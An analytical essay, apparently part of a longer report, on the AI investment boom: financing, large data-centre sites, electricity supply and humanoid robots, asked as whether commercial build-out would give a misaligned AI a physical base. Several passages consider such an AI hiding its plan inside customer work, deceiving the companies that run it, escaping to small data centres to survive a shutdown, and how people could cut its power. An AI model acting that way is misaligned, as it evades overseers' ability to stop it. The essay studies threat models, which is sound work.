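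Whether any of this weakens the reply depends on what "ordinary" means. If it means only that the wish to build comes from people and not from an AI, then Zuckerberg's ambition and the US government's rivalry with China both count as ordinary motives. The second premise then holds with a small change in wording, to say that people will build the base for their own reasons, some of them commercial.

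The reply also has to explain why nobody stops the construction. Lee's local official has no reason to worry about a car manufacturer's robot factory, but may well worry about a company that says it is building superintelligence. If that company gets its permits anyway, the build-up objection is weaker than the reply suggests, because people can hear an alarming purpose stated openly and still let the work continue. But openness also helps opponents organise, and voters have begun to resist data centres, though mostly over bills, water and pollution. The reply's claim that the construction needs no secrecy is stronger than its claim that the construction will look harmless.

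These larger motives also change what would stop construction. A company that only wants profit should stop building when it expects none, but one that thinks the first superintelligence will be worth more than everything else it owns may continue through years of losses, as long as it can keep borrowing. A government that fears a rival may pay for construction that no investor would fund.

### Where the money comes from

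Until recently, the largest companies could pay for all this out of the cash their businesses produced. By Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had $209 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after paying for operations, equipment and buildings) in the year to September 2025, and $62 billion the following year.

Amazon's spending has exceeded its operating cash flow by the most. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion over the year to September 2026, and its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, so it spent about $1.25 on property and equipment for every dollar its operations brought in. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, partly because it paid a European fine and bought inventory for sales of its own AI chips. Meta's was also negative. Only Microsoft's was still positive, according to Cailian Press (财联社).

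Borrowing fills much of the gap. The Bank of England expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports these figures and the Bank's estimate that the companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. Off-balance-sheet commitments are promises to pay later that do not count as debt in a company's accounts, such as a lease on a data centre still under construction. Faisal (2026) notes in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the $4 trillion measures exposure, not losses, and covers SpaceX as well as the five companies in the table. Alphabet alone had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the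 end of September, more than four times its capex for the year.

Some of the money also returns to the investor as sales. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which then spends it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid anything yet. Cloud companies do something similar when they invest in AI developers that rent their servers, as Amazon has with Anthropic and Microsoft has with OpenAI. These deals make sales a less reliable sign of demand, but the chips still arrive and run whether or not the buyer ever makes a profit.

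The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and that trouble in one part of the financial system was more likely to spread to others. Companies often borrow through separate legal entities, with a large technology company guaranteeing the debt or promising to rent the building, so an outsider can't easily tell who would bear a loss. The Bank thought the commitments could come under strain if people came to expect less revenue from AI. It also said that AI investment had supported global growth and that the financial system had so far been resilient. Investors were already nervous, and in one week that month the companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered.

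### What would a bust leave behind?

These finances suggest an objection to the reply, which is that people could halt the build-up by accident, without anyone noticing a dangerous AI. Companies that spend more than they earn depend on lenders and shareholders. If AI revenue disappoints, lenders will ask for higher interest or refuse to lend, customers with little money of their own will cancel orders, and suppliers that invested in those customers will lose both sales and their investments. Construction would then stop, and the base might stay unfinished for years.

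Supporters of the reply can answer that earlier busts left the equipment in place. Investors put large sums into British railways in the 1840s and many lost their money, but trains ran on the new lines for generations. Telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone needed. Many went bankrupt, and other companies later bought the cable cheaply and used it to carry internet traffic. An AI that needed a physical base could use one whether or not its builders had made money.

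The railway case supports the objection too. The bust left the finished track in place, but companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had authorised. Nobody has even planned most of the physical base that a self-sufficient AI would need. A bust in 2027 would leave behind data centres and power stations, but not automated mines or chip plants, because nobody has built them.

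Chips also lose their value much faster than track or cable. In the third quarter, Alphabet put about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for about six years. The other 35% went into data centres, parts of which should last for up to 40 years. At Microsoft, about three-quarters of capex now goes on short-lived assets such as processors, compared with half the previous year. Even six years may be optimistic. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) quotes Amazon's announcement that it had retired some of its servers and network equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in a single quarter.

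If Alphabet stopped buying servers now, and its servers last six years as it estimates, almost none of its current ones would still be in service by the early 2030s. The data centre buildings, cooling systems and grid connections would remain. Anyone restarting the buildout could fill them with new chips and save years of construction, but would need a working chip industry, which a bust would also hurt.

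But the bust might slow the loss of value. Owners usually replace a chip because a newer one does more work for the same electricity, not because the old one has stopped working. If nobody could afford newer chips, owners would have reason to run the old ones for longer, and companies that bought them from bankrupt owners could rent them out cheaply. The chips would still wear out eventually, especially if owners cut back on technicians and spare parts.

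How much a bust would help people therefore depends on how long it lasted. A slump of a year or two would delay the build-out and perhaps leave the surviving companies with cheap buildings and electricity. Over a ten-year slump, most of the chips would wear out, and people would have much more time to learn how to make AI safe. A government that saw AI as a matter of national security might not let a slump last that long.

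## What are the largest data-centre projects, and what do they supply?

Data-centre spending adds to the physical base only once the chips are running. Before then, a company may announce a site, sign a lease, clear the land and put up the walls, and it can change its plans at each of these stages. Stargate, the most publicised project of the boom, has sites at all of them.

Companies measure the size of a data centre in two ways. IT power is the electricity that the computing hardware can draw. Total facility power also includes cooling and other equipment, and is 20–50% higher according to Epoch AI, which tracks 99 AI data centres. A site with 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power can therefore have 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of total facility power.

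### Stargate

OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025 as a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists the first shareholders as OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX.

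Six months later, the new company had not made a deal to build any data centres, PYMNTS reported in *Stargate Dials Back Near-Term Goal Amid Disagreement Over Data Center Sites*. But Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already well advanced, because work there had begun before Stargate existed. Builders started clearing the land in May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

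Fortune (2025) reported that the partners added five sites in September 2025, bringing their plans to nearly 7 GW. By April 2026 OpenAI said it had passed its target of securing 10 GW in the United States, three years early. It had secured more than 3 GW of this in the previous 90 days, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), "securing" here means signing contracts, and Stargate had by then become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans.

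That same month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US sites with more than 9 GW of planned capacity, of which only Abilene was running. OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW. "We considered expanding it further," OpenAI executive Sachin Katti wrote, but the company chose other locations, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Microsoft then signed with Crusoe for a 900 MW site next door, so OpenAI's cancellation took little away from the physical base.

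SemiAnalysis, a research firm that reviews each site dozens of times a year, disputes claims that half of the US data centres planned for 2026 are late or cancelled. Over six months, it changed its forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 by only about 1%, and its forecast for buildings that companies rent from others by less than 5%.

Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, describes OpenAI's shift from building computing capacity to renting it. OpenAI signed the Ohio lease in August. It covers about 8 GW of IT power in Pike County, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the data centre, and OpenAI will pay for each part only once it is ready. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 MW in 2028 and the rest by 2032, if the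 permits, environmental reviews and financing are in place.

The table lists OpenAI's announced US sites. Sizes are total facility power, except for Pike County, where the figure is IT power, and Georgia, where OpenAI's announced figure may be either.

| Site | Planned size (GW) | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Operating, probably in full since November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Under construction in April 2026; first building due late in the year |
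| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Under construction in September 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Under construction in July 2026, with no power online |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundation work in early 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundation work in early 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | Some land cleared by early 2026 |
| Georgia | 3.2 | Announced in July 2026 |
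| Pike County, Ohio | 8 | Leased in August 2026; first part due in 2028 |

*OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) gives $30 billion as the announced price of the Georgia project. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion for about a third of the Georgia site's power, so the Georgia figure probably leaves out most of the chips. Unlike the other projects on the list, Lordstown is mainly a factory, where SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn make AI servers and other data-centre equipment.

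It is hard to tell what is running even at Abilene. In April Epoch AI thought that four of the eight buildings were in use. Oracle then posted that 200 MW was operational, which is the IT power of two buildings, and Epoch AI changed its start date for the other two to late May. In September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two have been running since 1 November, based only on the roughly seven months Building 3 took to go from a similar stage to operation. If that is right, OpenAI can now use about an eighth of the 9 GW that the first seven sites would supply, nearly two years after the announcement.

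### The other giant sites

The largest operating site in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. It led Epoch AI's September ranking with an estimated 946 MW. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, ahead of it. Colossus 2 then grew to 1,246 MW and retook the lead.

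Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI also converts each site's computing power into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022.

| Operating site | Owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | Computing power (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
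| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

These figures are estimates. Epoch AI says its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so sites close together in the ranking could easily be in the wrong order. Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has less computing capacity, because Amazon fills the site with its own chips.

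Larger sites are under construction. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, New Carlisle 1,925 MW, Stargate's New Mexico site 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, 1,632 MW. Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has started, so these figures are firmer than announcements, but most of the equipment they cover does not exist yet.

Google has no site in the top five. Its data centre at Papillion, Nebraska, held the record in August 2024 with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the record has since doubled every seven months. But Google still has a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips are equivalent to two million H100s, or about twice the Abilene site's computing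 power. Google probably spreads its share over many sites, and some TPUs go to other companies. Anthropic uses about 126,000 TPUs at the Lake Mariner site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces it from a ground-breaking ceremony in October 2023 to three operating buildings in August 2026. It draws about 14% as much power as Colossus 2 but has 5% of the computing power, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. Epoch AI expects Horinger's power to double to 351 MW by early 2028, when it would still have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's present computing power. Chinese builders can put up the halls, and a local report mentions up to 50 buildings, but the chips are harder to get. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, a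 gap that should shrink to 11 times by 2028. Governments may want to match each other's build-up, but for now China cannot do so at this scale.

### From megawatts to chips, and from chips to copies

Abilene is a good site for working out what a megawatt buys, because its builder has disclosed roughly how many chips are in each building. Epoch AI puts the figure at 50,400 chips and 103 MW of IT power. Dividing one by the other gives the power per chip:

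103,000 kW ÷ 50,400 chips ≈ 2.04 kW per chip

Eight such buildings hold about 403,000 chips. The 2.04 kW per chip includes a share of the power used by the other server hardware and the network connecting the servers.

In June 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured how many coding agents a system can run at once without becoming too slow for its users. Each agent is one copy of a model working through a long programming task, reading files, running tools and editing code. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the test, which replays recordings of real tasks and adds agents until the system misses its speed target. Nvidia reports that its newest tested system ran 57.5 agents per chip at 30 tokens (word fragments) per second with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. If every chip at Abilene did as well, the site could run about 23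 million agents at once.

Nvidia also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt, but that benchmark covers only the power used by the processors and their memory. Cooling, networking and the rest of the server take up more than half of the power at a real site, so the total it implies for Abilene, more than 50 million agents, is too high.

Karnofsky's assumption of 10^14 operations per second for each copy gives a similar answer. Epoch AI puts Abilene's capacity at 2.02 × 10^21 operations per second, enough for 20 million copies. The close agreement is partly luck. Some of Abilene's chips are older than the ones in the benchmark, a leading model may need more computing than DeepSeek's, and no site runs all of its chips at full speed all day. Still, one site could plausibly run millions of copies of a capable model. The AI chips that companies worldwide had bought by the end of 2025, about 20 million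 H100-equivalents, could have run some 400 million copies on Karnofsky's assumption, more than the 300 million in his imagined workforce.

If the commercial build-out reply is right, a misaligned AI would get this capacity without having to ask for it. OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model at Abilene, and a developer that has trained a model will run as many copies as customers pay for. But those copies do customers' work, so an AI that wanted to use a large share of the chips for its own plan would have to either take them from paying users, who might complain, or hide the plan inside the ordinary work. The number of chips is a poor guide to how easily an AI could do either.

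### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If each year's sales are 2.5 times the previous year's, chips sold in the past 12 months make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). After three more years at this pace, quarterly sales would be about 16 times as large. But the stock would stop growing as soon as people stopped buying chips, and most of the computing power an AI could expect to have in 2029 is still only a forecast.

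Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. Most of the difference comes from newer chips, which are better suited to running many agents at once, so tracking only power stations and buildings would have missed much of the increase. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. The capacity figure is more relevant to the reply because it directly measures room for copies.

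### The people inside

OpenAI expects its Pike County site to provide 2,500 long-term operating jobs. With 8 GW of IT power, that is one worker for every 3.2 MW, or about 1,600 chips at Abilene's power per chip. OpenAI has an interest in promising the county many jobs, but the staffing at Abilene looks similar. Projections there are for a few hundred workers, and 300 would have about 1,300 chips each. One worker may therefore look after the hardware for tens of thousands of agents.

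Technicians still install servers and replace failed parts by hand. At the failure rate Wen and colleagues give for a cluster of 100,000 processors, a site of Abilene's size would have about 350 failures a day. Software can work around many of them for a while. OpenAI and Nvidia plan to use Pike County to learn how better design and software can lengthen the time between interruptions, which would save them money and reduce the number of repairs an AI depended on.

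Building a data centre takes far more people than running it. OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs in Pike County over six years, 14 for every permanent job. An AI that relied on people to keep the present chips running would need the cooperation of a few thousand workers at the largest sites, not counting those at power stations and suppliers. It would also need the cooperation of construction workers to build the next generation of sites.

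### Few places, many places

Chips are more useful when they are close together. To train a large model, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, which is easier over short connections inside one site. Close links also help when running a model. Nvidia's newest system links 72 chips closely enough to share the work of one model, and Artificial Analysis found that such rack-sized systems ran more agents per chip and per megawatt than single servers.

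Giant sites are also easy to find. Epoch AI starts from company announcements, news reports and social media, then studies satellite images and permits. At Abilene it counted parked cars to judge whether a building had moved from construction to operation, and at Horinger it looked for water vapour above the cooling towers. If a small research group can track a Chinese company's data centre, a government could certainly locate every site of that size. The owner of a site can also switch it off.

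A satellite picture shows chillers and substations, which look the same whatever the software inside is doing, so it would give Lee's local official no new reason to object. Even though people do notice the build-up, this does little to support the build-up objection.

The giant sites also hold less of the world's computing power than their size suggests. The five largest now hold the equivalent of 4.9 million H100s, which is roughly a tenth of the world's stock if that stock has kept growing at about its recent rate since the end of 2025. All the sites that Epoch AI tracked in March 2026 held about 26%, according to its *Largest AI Data Center*. The rest is in smaller or older data centres, and Epoch AI says that those below 100 MW are harder to find. According to Epoch AI, much of this computing power belongs to companies unconnected to the leading AI developers, so an AI would have to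 break in or pay to use it.

An AI would need little computing capacity elsewhere to survive a shutdown of the largest sites. At Abilene's power per chip, a building with 1 MW of IT power could run about 490 chips, enough for some 28,000 agents on the benchmark's figures. Turning off the five largest sites would reduce the number of agents an AI could run and make it much harder to train a successor, but a copy of the model that had already escaped to a small data centre could keep running there.

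One company's models can also run in several of the largest data centres at once. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and the software company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. To stop a misaligned Anthropic model, Amazon and SpaceXAI would each have to act, or Anthropic would have to stop it everywhere itself. At Abilene, Oracle can cut off the chips and OpenAI can stop its software, so either could halt the work without the other's consent. A dangerous AI there would have to deceive both companies, unless each relied on the other to monitor it.

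## Where does the electricity come from, and who can cut it off?

A data centre's electricity supplier can shut it down by cutting the power, without help from the company that owns the chips or the one that developed the model. But AI companies have been making their own power deals since 2024, and some now generate electricity on site. If they stop needing a utility, people could lose one of the simplest ways to stop a misaligned AI.

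### The usual arrangement, and why companies stopped waiting for it

A large data centre usually buys electricity from the local utility. A high-voltage line brings it to a substation on the site, where transformers lower the voltage. If the line fails, batteries power the servers for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Operators often store enough diesel for a day or two and have contracts for further deliveries. The utility can disconnect the site, and a 2025 Texas law requires large new data centres to install equipment for disconnecting them when the grid runs short of power.

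To connect a data centre to the grid, its owner applies to the utility or grid operator, which studies whether the existing lines and power stations can handle the extra load. If they can't, somebody has to build new ones, which can take years. Applications for projects that may never go ahead make the wait longer. According to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, 140 proposed data centres in Britain could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand.

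Waiting costs a lot of money. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) cites an estimate by the data firm Cleanview that AI data centres can bring in $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 1 GW site that opens a year early would earn an extra $10–12 billion. SpaceX's investment of nearly $3 billion in gas turbines shows how much one company was willing to pay to avoid the wait (Gizmodo, *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines*).

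### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to IEA figures in The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Their consumption rose by 17% in 2025, while total demand rose by 3%. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts that data centre consumption will double by 2030 and that use by AI-focused data centres will triple. That would be about 3% of world consumption, according to the IEA's central forecast in PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*.

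Data centres' share of electricity use is higher in the United States. Gaffney puts it at 4–5% now and cites a projection of 9–17% by 2030 from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. The IEA expects data centres to account for about half of the growth in US electricity demand up to 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

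The global forecast implies that the boom will slow down. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that continued and chips did twice as much work per watt every two years, electricity use would grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year (2.5/√2) and be more than 15 times as high after five years. Either chip sales will soon grow much more slowly, perhaps for lack of power, or the forecast is far too low.

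Even if data centers used 3% of the world's electricity, an AI that could redirect the other 97% would have plenty. Companies are short of power lines and generators in the places where they want to build.

### Contracts that still rely on the public grid

Many of the best-known deals change who pays for a power station without changing how electricity reaches the data centre. A technology company agrees to buy a station's output for many years, but the station feeds the public grid, and the data centre draws from the grid somewhere else. The data centre can therefore keep running on electricity from other stations if that station breaks down, but it loses power if the utility disconnects it, even while the station is still running.

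Microsoft signed a contract of this kind in September 2024, agreeing to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, for 20 years. The reactor's owner, Constellation, had shut it in 2019 because it was losing money. It can produce about 835 MW. The companies did not publish the price of the electricity. Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* puts project spending on the restart at about $1.6 billion.

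Constellation wants the reactor at Three Mile Island, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, running before the end of 2027 (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026). The US nuclear regulator finished its environmental review in September (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Constellation also needed permission to put the electricity into the grid, and in June federal energy regulators let it transfer 760 MW of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). Including this one, owners are trying to revive three closed US reactors with a combined capacity of 2.25 GW (Tom's Hardware, *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*).

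In 2024 Amazon paid $650 million for a data-centre campus beside Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear station in Pennsylvania, planning to take up to 960 MW directly from the plant instead of through the public grid. Other utilities objected that the campus would still benefit from the grid without paying its share, and federal regulators refused to let the direct supply grow from 300 to 480 MW. In June 2025 Amazon agreed to buy 1,920 MW from Talen through the grid until 2042, twice what it had first planned, for about $18 billion. That same month, Meta agreed to buy the output of Constellation's 1,121 MW Clinton reactor in Illinois for 20 years from June 2027. Clinton will continue to supply the grid.

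Google and Amazon have also backed small reactors, which manufacturers hope to build in series. Google agreed in October 2024 to buy up to 500 MW from Kairos Power's reactors by 2035. The first is a 50 MW plant in Tennessee, planned for 2030, which will sell its electricity to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. Amazon joined a $500 million investment in X-energy the same month. Its first project there is a 320 MW plant in Washington state, planned for the early 2030s, and the two companies aim for 5 GW by 2039. A small reactor could one day supply a data centre directly from beside it, but neither programme is due to deliver electricity before 2030.

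### Generating electricity at the site

Gas turbines are much quicker to install. SpaceXAI uses them to power Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre. The turbines burn gas in Southaven, Mississippi, and cables carry the electricity across the state line to Memphis. The company began installing them on 1 August 2025, according to Earthjustice's *60 day notice of intent to sue xAI Southaven Mississippi*, a legal letter that lists at least 27 turbines totalling 495 MW. Gaffney reports that state regulators had counted 69 by July 2026, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. They could produce about 1,775 MW, nearly as much as the three revived reactors combined.

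SpaceX says in its 2026 share prospectus that Colossus 2 can run entirely on this gas plant. The company's older Memphis data centre, Colossus, buys grid power when the utility has enough and switches to its own generators and batteries when the utility cuts the supply.

Colossus was supposed to run without the grid too. According to a CNBC film summarised in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), the plan failed because the data centre's changing demand damaged the turbines, and the company went back to TVA. Chips that train a model together start and pause together, so a site's power use can jump or fall within a second. The change barely affects a large grid, but a small group of turbines has to absorb all of it unless batteries smooth it out. SpaceX now has what it calls the world's largest installation of Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries.

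Data centres can also generate power on site with fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. This makes them quieter and reduces some kinds of pollution. American Electric Power, a US utility, agreed in November 2024 to buy up to 1 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy for data centres, starting with 100 MW. In October 2025 the investment firm Brookfield said it would invest up to $5 billion in Bloom's fuel cells for AI sites. Fuel cells use the same pipelines as turbines, so a data centre that switched from turbines to fuel cells would depend just as much on a gas supplier.

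Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, but they supply very little of the power around Memphis. Electrek reports that SpaceXAI's batteries mostly store electricity from gas, and that the company had plans for one 100 MW solar farm. That farm might average 25 MW over the year, a quarter of its maximum output and about 2% of what the chips at Colossus 2 can draw. To supply the whole site, including cooling, SpaceXAI would need roughly 6 GW of panels, covering well over 100 square kilometres, and enough batteries for nights and cloudy weather.

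### What would stop Colossus 2?

Colossus 2 needs at least 1.5 GW when all its chips are in use, including power for cooling and other equipment. SpaceX describes its batteries as "gigawatt-scale". If they can deliver 1 GW for two to four hours, as Megapacks typically can, they hold 2–4 gigawatt-hours, enough to run the site for one to three hours. The table assumes that the site can't draw power from the grid. The last time in the table comes from the Southaven dispute, and the others are rough estimates based on how such plants usually work.

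| What people do | What happens | Time until most chips stop |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the turbines and disconnect the batteries | The power fails | Minutes |
| Close the gas pipeline | The turbines stop and the batteries run down | One to several hours |
| Stop operating and repairing the plant | Safety systems shut down faulty turbines, and nobody restarts them | Days to weeks |
| Stop delivering spare parts | Filters clog and the hottest parts of the turbines wear out | Months to a few years |
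| Challenge the permits | The company appeals, negotiates or replaces the turbines | Months to years, if ever |

Fuel is the weakest point. Turbines that are 35% efficient would need about 10 million cubic metres of gas a day to produce 1.5 GW, far too much to store in tanks. Some turbines can burn diesel instead, but the site would then need about 10 million litres a day, or about 300 tanker loads.

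The gas supply also depends on the public grid, because some gas pumps and processing plants run on electricity. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, utilities cut off power to some gas facilities, which left power stations with less gas and made the blackouts worse. A data centre with its own turbines could therefore lose power in a long regional blackout, even if it had no grid connection.

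A gas plant would probably keep running longer without staff than without fuel. Turbines run automatically for long periods, and a site with dozens of them would lose power gradually as individual turbines failed. But a leak, a fire or a fault in the shared controls could stop many at once. Manufacturers typically recommend an inspection after about 8,000 operating hours, or 11 months of continuous running, and a major overhaul after a few years.

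Legal action has been far slower. Mississippi decided that portable turbines could run for up to a year without air permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over this in April 2026 because of pollution, not AI risk. In June, Gaffney reports, the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off Colossus 2's power source would threaten AI innovation and national security. Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026) reports that a judge refused. Ireland's *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court later rejected SpaceX's own attempt to end the case.

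SpaceXAI has agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026). *SpaceXAI promet enfin de retirer ses turbines litigieuses d'ici 2027* (Begeek, 2026) dates the removal from August 2026 to July 2027, so some may still be there almost two years after the first arrived. In November the state's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). The dispute has so far changed which turbines SpaceXAI may use but has not shut down Colossus 2.

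This record counts against the build-up objection. Neighbours could hear the turbines, and regulators eventually counted them, but the company had built a power station the size of Mississippi's largest before the state and the courts settled whether it was legal. The federal government, which would have to act in an emergency, argued for keeping it running. The government might take a different view if an AI were openly attacking people, and a pipeline operator could then cut off the gas without waiting for a court.

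### Does reliable power make a site independent?

A supporter of the build-up objection can say that all these deals secure electricity for a business without making it independent of people. SpaceX's prospectus supports this. In it, the company warns investors that its growth depends on affordable gas, a supply of turbines and related equipment, and rules that allow large gas plants. A company with its own power station relies on a gas supplier, a turbine manufacturer and trained operators instead of a utility.

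However, on-site power removes one independent party, the electricity supplier. SpaceXAI develops the AI model Grok, owns the chips at Colossus 2 and runs the power plant. If a misaligned Grok deceived the company's managers or took over its control systems, there would be no separate supplier that might notice a problem and disconnect the site. The gas company could still cut off the plant's fuel, but it has less reason to know what the data centre is doing.

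Supporters of the commercial build-out reply can add that making sites more reliable may also make them more independent. Owners lose money in every power cut, so they have reason to buy batteries, store fuel and spare parts, and automate repairs. Each of these steps lets the site run a little longer without outside help, though nobody intends to make it hard to shut down.

How far this goes depends on which interruptions are worth insuring against. Leaving aside running costs, the yearly value of protection is:

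chance of the interruption in a year × days lost × revenue per day

By Cleanview's figures, a 1 GW site earns about $30 million a day. If the site has a 5% chance each year of losing gas for a week, protection against that is worth about $10 million a year (0.05 × 7 × $30 million), which could pay for some stored fuel. If the annual chance of losing gas for a whole year is one in 10,000, protection against that is worth only about $1 million a year, while a year's supply of diesel would cost billions. The operator of a gas-powered site could therefore have ordinary business reasons to extend its independence from hours to days or weeks, but hardly to years.

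The need for reliability can also push companies back towards the grid. SpaceXAI returned to TVA when its turbines were inadequate, and Amazon accepted a grid supply in exchange for more power. The grid draws on hundreds of power stations, so it is usually more dependable than a private plant, and a company that cares only about reliability will often want both a grid connection and its own plant.

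A data centre would be even harder to cut off if its energy source needed no regular deliveries. A conventional US reactor runs for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, so one with a direct line to a data centre could outlast any gas plant cut off from its pipeline, if operators stayed to run it. Solar panels can work for decades with little maintenance. If solar power with batteries became the cheapest way to run a data centre, companies would stop relying on fuel suppliers just to save money.

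SpaceX wants to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and they would need no pipeline or local power permit. It expects to launch the first AI satellites as early as 2028, though it notes that nobody has operated such a system. It warns that it could not easily repair them, and it expects its existing satellites to last three to five years. An AI in orbit might run for years without a delivery, while Colossus 2 would last only hours without gas. The orbiting AI would still need people on the ground to build and launch replacement satellites.

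## How far has the investment in humanoid robots got?

Data centres and power plants still need people to repair them. Humanoid robots are the part of the boom that might take over this work, because their makers want to sell physical labour. When Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, in August 2021, he said that in the future "physical work will be a choice". Brett Adcock, the founder of the US robot maker Figure, wrote in the company's original plan that he expected the cost of labour to fall until it matched the price of renting a robot.

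### Money, prices and factories

Investors valued Figure at $2.6 billion in February 2024 and at $39 billion in September 2025, when it raised more than $1 billion. Apptronik, a Texas company that works with Google DeepMind, raised $520 million in February 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. The German company Agile Robots raised $500 million in November at a valuation of $8.5 billion, according to a headline beside Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Unitree, a Chinese company that makes some of the cheapest humanoids, opened a public share sale in August, according to Global Times' *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). It had applied to raise about 4.2 billion yuan ($600 million).

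These four sums total about $2.6 billion over fourteen months. At their 2026 rate, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spend that much on buildings and equipment in less than a day and a half. Investors are funding humanoid robots, but so far on a much smaller scale than computing power.

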